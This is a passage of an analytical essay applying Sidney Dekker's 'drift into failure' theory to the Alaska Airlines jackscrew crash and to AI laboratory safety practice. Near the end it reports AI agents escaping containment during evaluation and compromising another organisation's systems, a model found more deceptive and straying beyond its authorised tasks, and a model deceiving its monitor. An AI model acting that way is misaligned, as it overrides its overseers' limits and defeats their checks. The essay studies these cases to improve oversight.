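Dekker believes that organisations can manage drift. He advises managers to be uneasy when they hear that everything is getting faster, better and cheaper, and to keep some spare time and capacity so that a small disturbance does not spread. He also thinks boards need members with the standing to object when everyone else agrees. The small steps that make up drift give organisations a chance to intervene, because they happen often, are easy to reverse and are easier to question without putting people on the defensive. Outsiders, including staff from other workplaces, can notice what insiders have stopped seeing. When a technology behaves unexpectedly, managers should treat the surprise as information about the system and their own assumptions.

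In his 2011 book, Dekker advises overseers to follow the connections between parts instead of inspecting each part alone, according to a reader's published notes, *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*. At Alaska Airlines, this would have meant asking how a longer greasing interval affected the slack check and whether the designers had agreed to the change.

The Alaska case suggests that outsiders and dissent are not enough. The FAA inspector was an outsider, but he compared the proposed interval with the manufacturer's latest figure instead of the original one. The inspector who wanted to replace the nut dissented, but a colleague on a later shift overruled him by applying the written limit. Both safeguards needed a fixed point of comparison, such as the one the NTSB recommended when it asked the FAA to review every extended interval for critical parts against the original designers' assumptions.

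Dekker is sceptical of conventional oversight and writes that complex systems "cannot in principle be regulated". Yet after the crash the FAA ordered airlines to grease the jackscrew every 650 hours and check its slack every 2,000 hours. These ordinary rules reversed most of the drift at once.

### Whether anyone can see drift in time

According to the notes in *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, Dekker concedes in the book that drift is invisible from the inside and that people construct it in retrospect or, at most, apply the idea from outside. This is consistent with his view that no single account of an accident is the true one, but it makes the theory hard to test. Any organisation that has an accident will have made many small changes beforehand, and a writer looking for drift can select the ones that point toward the disaster. His five features also look very much like causes. He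 even uses a Newtonian metaphor for the conflict between production and protection, calling it the "major engine of drift".

In 2018 John Stoop, a Dutch researcher on accident investigation, called drift into failure an obsolete construct. Critics have also accused a study of New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010, of fitting events to the idea. The mine is an awkward example in any case, because it may never have had a safe state to drift away from. A royal commission counted 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the disaster and concluded that the company had pushed for coal before the mine was ready. The Alaska case is better evidence because its starting point is on record and anyone can measure the drift from it.

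Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that organisations migrate toward higher risk but argues that this is predictable. In her accident model, STAMP, accidents are failures to control a system's behaviour. Managers and regulators set limits, and they need accurate feedback to know whether the limits still hold. In 2004, Dekker drew on an early version of this work to describe drift as the gradual erosion of such limits. Leveson argues that designers can prevent the migration or that operators can detect it through leading indicators, which are measurements that change before an accident. One way to find these indicators is to list the assumptions a design's safety depends on and watch for any that stop being true.

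A rough calculation shows what this could have achieved at Alaska. It assumes that the jackscrew was as old as the aircraft and began with 0.007 inches of slack, the figure the NTSB used for other jackscrews whose initial slack was unknown. By September 1997, after 17,699 flight hours, the slack was 0.033 inches even on the more favourable measurement. At that average rate, it would pass the 0.040-inch limit after about 4,800 more hours, halfway to the next check. This calculation requires no knowledge of the crash. The inspector who wanted to replace the nut described the same worry to investigators, asking how much further it had to go with two years left until the next check.

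But the calculation would not have predicted the crash, because the nut later wore much faster than before. The NTSB also found that measurement errors could reach 0.030 inches, nearly as much as the limit. Leveson's approach would have given Alaska a good reason to check again sooner, which might have been enough, but a leading indicator depends on accurate measurement.

Others also saw parts of the problem. Eleven weeks before the crash, a supervisor in the FAA office that oversaw the airline wrote that without more inspectors "the risk of incidents or accidents at Alaska Airlines is heightened". The warning is evidence against the claim that drift is invisible from inside, though officials who ask for more staff probably often give such warnings, and most are not followed by a crash.

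To find out whether drift is a useful warning sign, researchers would need to study organisations that drifted and had no accident. The NTSB collected a little of this evidence. Some DC-9 operators greased their jackscrews as rarely as every 2,530 hours, almost the same interval as Alaska Airlines, and operators of the newer MD-90 and Boeing 717 did so every 3,600 hours. At least one operator of this family of aircraft went longer than Alaska between slack checks. If many organisations stretch their limits this far without harm, the stretching alone is a weak predictor, and researchers should look for what distinguishes the organisations that have accidents, such as badly done work or missing records.

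In a fair test, outsiders would see the maintenance records of several airlines up to a certain date and try to pick out the dangerous cases without knowing which airline later crashed. Researchers could also study drift that reversed, which accident investigators have little reason to explain. Alaska Airlines shortened its greasing interval by nearly 30% in 1987 through the same kind of rescheduling that later lengthened it, so local decisions do not always move an organisation toward danger.

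## How AI safety writers use Dekker's argument

Writers on AI safety seldom cite Dekker, and those who do are mostly interested in drift. They rarely discuss his critique of the Newtonian-Cartesian view. Several AI safety writers reach similar conclusions about accidents, but they draw on Nancy Leveson, Charles Perrow or Diane Vaughan instead.

### Similar ideas from other sources

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, examine the properties that make a system prone to accidents instead of looking for a root cause. They cite Perrow, Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook, but not Dekker. They borrow the term "practical drift" from Snook, who used it to explain how practice moved away from procedure and led to the Black Hawk shootdown. Staff find quicker ways to do their own jobs, and the parts of the organisation stop working closely together. This may do no harm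 until an emergency or an unusual mission requires tight coordination that nobody is prepared for any more.

Some AI safety writers also describe a technical failure that resembles drift. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run a machine, sometimes work well for a long time, then suddenly oscillate before settling down again. During the stable period, the controller's inputs vary too little to keep its settings accurate, so the settings wander. An organisation that has gone a long time without an accident has a similar problem, because it learns little about how close it is to one.

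Drift matters less in Williams and Yampolskiy's worked examples. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay was online for about a day, which left little time for anyone's practices to drift. Williams and Yampolskiy write that having a person check each message before it was posted would have kept the incident from the public. This is a claim about a missing barrier and a but-for cause, the kind of reasoning Hopkins defends in the Swiss cheese model.

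Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, relies on Leveson. His 2022 handbook chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied her lessons to AI. He returned to her work in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. The report defined system safety broadly enough to include organisational structures and human factors, but, as his title suggests, Dobbe thinks the field is still far from working that way.

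*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is the closest parallel to Dekker's critique of the Newtonian view, though it does not cite him either. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to the demand that safety researchers show how their work directly prevents a particular failure, which they say assumes linear causality and excludes feedback loops and indirect causes. A better safety culture or a larger safety team may prevent many accidents even if nobody can say which ones. Making safety features cheaper may also prevent accidents, because future designers will be more likely to include them.

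One reader of an online version of this argument objected that nonlinear methods are very hard to apply to a community of researchers, and said the closest attempt they knew of was the modelling of Covid-19. The reader added that scientists can break a nonlinear system into parts if they use statistics and repeated calculation, and that the argument's own advice was a list of separate factors to attend to. The last point is fair, because the list includes safety culture, team resources and incentives but does not explain how they interact.

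The advice does not depend on complexity theory, however. A road authority can know that lower speed limits save lives without knowing whose lives they save. The greater danger is that researchers could defend almost any project as indirectly useful. As a partial check, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring whether a method improves a stated safety goal and whether it also makes AI systems more capable in general.

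### Drift on the scale of civilisation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, presents "Dekker's Drift into Failure model" in the safety engineering chapter of his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, after the accident models of Rasmussen and Leveson. He criticises chain-of-events reasoning at greater length earlier in the chapter but does not mention Dekker there. His reading list for the chapter, on the book's website, includes Leveson and Perrow but not Dekker.

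The textbook's example of an accident without a broken part is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could switch off the engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered a landing, the software cut the engines and the craft fell. Each part did what its designers intended. The accident still had but-for causes, since the craft would not have fallen then if the software had ignored signals from the unfolding legs.

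In section 4.6, Hendrycks applies drift to humanity as a whole and suggests that many minor events could add up to an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could not recover. In his example, competition leads an AI company to spend less on information security. Someone leaks a powerful AI system, and a malicious person then uses it to release a deadly pathogen. He concludes that broad measures may work better than measures aimed at a single risk.

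The conclusion is reasonable, but the example is a chain of events of the kind he criticises. Better security could stop the chain at the leak, and screening orders for dangerous DNA might stop it later. He also adds wars and other upheavals to the possible causes of societal drift, although a war is not a small step. Dekker's idea is more precise when applied to one organisation, because an investigator can compare current practice with an earlier standard. Organisational drift also differs from the alignment drift that Joshua Clymer and colleagues discussed in 2025, in which an AI system's goals or behaviour change.

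### The Boeing 737 MAX and the AI laboratories

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the fullest use of drift in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They cite Dekker's 2011 book for its account of drift under competition, but their main concept is Vaughan's normalization of deviance. They draw four mechanisms from Dekker and Vaughan, trace them through three disasters and argue that all four now operate at the leading AI companies.

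| Mechanism | Main historical case | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work stops warnings reaching people who could act | Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
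| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it would spare airlines expensive simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable at the time.

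Faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis for the FAA, and FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

The growth of MCAS is a good example of drift, and the FAA's role fits Dekker's account of a protective structure that adopts the company's view of what is normal. But a conventional investigator looking for a weak component would also have found MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

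The case also fits badly with the claim that normalization of deviance needs no villains, only small steps that look reasonable when taken. Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that its culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing reassured regulators by citing the system's record on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

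### What three disasters can show

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 organisations in a dangerous industry have all four mechanisms, and that three organisations, all among those 90, suffer a disaster. Somebody who studies only the disasters will find the mechanisms every time. But an organisation with the mechanisms has a 3.3% chance of disaster, compared with 3% for the industry as a whole, so finding them barely helps to predict which organisation is in danger.

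They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every sector it covered, including aviation, rail and healthcare. They take this as a sign that the problem is general. But commercial aviation is very safe, so the finding also suggests that many organisations normalize deviance without a catastrophe.

Barkett and colleagues admit a similar weakness in their evidence about AI companies. Safety researchers have left, companies have revised their safety policies, and models that pass tests sometimes behave in worrying ways in use. This is consistent with drift, but also with organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. At Alaska Airlines, anyone could compare the greasing interval with the manufacturer's original one. AI has no mature standard of this kind, so Barkett and colleagues warn that whatever the industry currently does can become the standard.

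Their best proposal is to use AI companies' dated safety policies as the fixed point of comparison that the FAA inspector lacked. The leading companies publish policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Researchers could classify every revision of these policies as stricter or looser and record what happened just before it. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but should loosen the policies and follow competitors' releases if the companies are drifting.

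Some revisions would be hard to classify. A company might drop a test because it has a better one, or loosen a rule because the danger was smaller than expected, and it might announce either change shortly after a rival's release. The results would be more convincing if the people classifying the revisions did not know the dates of rivals' releases.

### An accident investigator for AI

Barkett and colleagues want a body for AI modelled on the NTSB, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. This is an odd choice for writers who draw on Dekker, because he used the NTSB's work as an example of Newtonian-Cartesian thinking. The two positions are compatible if the new body copies the NTSB's independence and openness but doesn't have to name a probable cause. The NTSB did include the drift in its explanation of the Alaska crash, even though it used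 the probable-cause format.

A harder problem is that the NTSB mostly learns from accidents after they happen, while Barkett and colleagues fear an AI failure so large that nobody could recover from it or work out what went wrong. So they also recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reporting like the kind pilots use. This could reveal smaller failures, but people do not usually report what they consider normal, as the Alaska case showed.

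Another of their recommendations deals with drift more directly. A company that releases a model in stages should have to show that the model is safe before each expansion. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. The people who can stop a release should also not answer to those under pressure to ship it.

### Components and known hazards

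Kroll and colleagues cite Dekker's book once, on maintenance. Risk calculations often assume that staff will maintain equipment and follow procedures, but organisations undervalue this work, so the calculated risk is too low. They also cite a 2002 paper by Dekker and David Woods on helping people and automation work together. They don't use his argument about Newton and Descartes, although their complaint about AI safety is very similar. They argue that the field focuses on components by training models to behave better, scoring them on benchmarks and adding filters, but safety depends on the whole sociotechnical system.

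One of their best examples is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used patients' healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been concerned about bias. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

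Their other examples are less convincing. One is a badly formatted update to a security program, which crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. The damage spread because so many organisations relied on the same program, but the update was still a faulty component, and the supplier could have prevented the crash by testing it properly.

An AI agent is also a more active component than a jackscrew, because it can carry out a series of actions on its own. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment by exploiting several weaknesses in succession, then compromised another organisation's working systems. The surrounding system failed to contain the agents, but their behaviour also mattered. This makes it hard to defend Kroll and colleagues' rejection of questions about risk "from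 AI" as a disaster in itself. Work on a model's own behaviour is one of the safeguards in the larger system that Kroll and colleagues want people to study.

Kroll and colleagues disagree with Dekker about whether people can foresee disasters. They call it a misconception that disasters arise from inherently unforeseeable interactions, and say that people knew about the hazards but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. They are not entirely consistent, because they also say that designers would probably have removed a dangerous behaviour if they had foreseen it. But some people in an organisation can know about a hazard while those in charge do not understand it, or cannot pick out the warning about it from many others.

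The disagreement affects what an AI company should do. If the hazards are mostly unknown, it should keep spare time and make decisions that are easy to reverse, but if its staff already know about them, it should give those staff the power to stop a release. Kroll and colleagues favour giving critics real authority, and cite experiments in which devil's advocates had little effect when their dissent was not genuine. Giving critics authority suits AI companies because many of their employees study the dangers and write about them publicly.

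Kroll and colleagues borrow a model from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large internet services running. Engineers and managers agree beforehand on an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer, the team postpones new features. Executives can usually overrule the limit, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. A fixed budget counteracts drift because staff compare each month with the agreed figure and not with the month before. It works best for failures that happen often enough to be counted, so it would suit minor breaches of an agent's permissions better than catastrophes.

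### Alignment techniques that fail together

Dekker's ideas also bear on defence in depth, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for AI. A company might train a model to behave well, limit what it can do, and have a second model monitor it. In a 2025 paper on alignment strategies, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai ask whether such techniques fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques with seven ways they can fail. For instance, a model that can deceive its trainers may also deceive the system that monitors it.

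Dung and Mai ask the question raised by the calculation with four barriers, but they can study it without treating AI companies as complex systems. Dekker's point about budgets applies here too. Two techniques with no technical flaw in common may still fail together because the company cut the time for testing both.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 provide evidence for and against drift. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This counts against a simple story of drift, because an internal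 check stopped a commercially important product during intense competition.

One cancelled release does not show that the standard is stable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. The safeguard worked if that model passed the tests its predecessor had failed, but if OpenAI relaxed the tests or the passing mark in between, the episode would more closely resemble the crossed-out instruction to replace the nut at Alaska Airlines. To tell which happened, an outsider would need both models' test results and the standard applied to each.

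By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) describes his departure and OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. One resignation cannot establish which side is right. But if Robinson is right, his account weakens Dekker's claim that drift is invisible from the inside, because a well-placed insider noticed that something was wrong.

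Both companies have also let in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work with them and can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

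These arrangements reverse the one at Boeing, where the company's own employees did much of the regulator's work. They also partly answer the complaint by Barkett and colleagues, published shortly before, that AI companies certify themselves, but they fall short of the group's recommendation that evaluation not depend on the developer's cooperation. The evaluators could also come to share the companies' idea of what is normal, as Dekker would expect. They can guard against this better by judging each new model against the safety standards the company published earlier and reporting any change in those standards as a finding.
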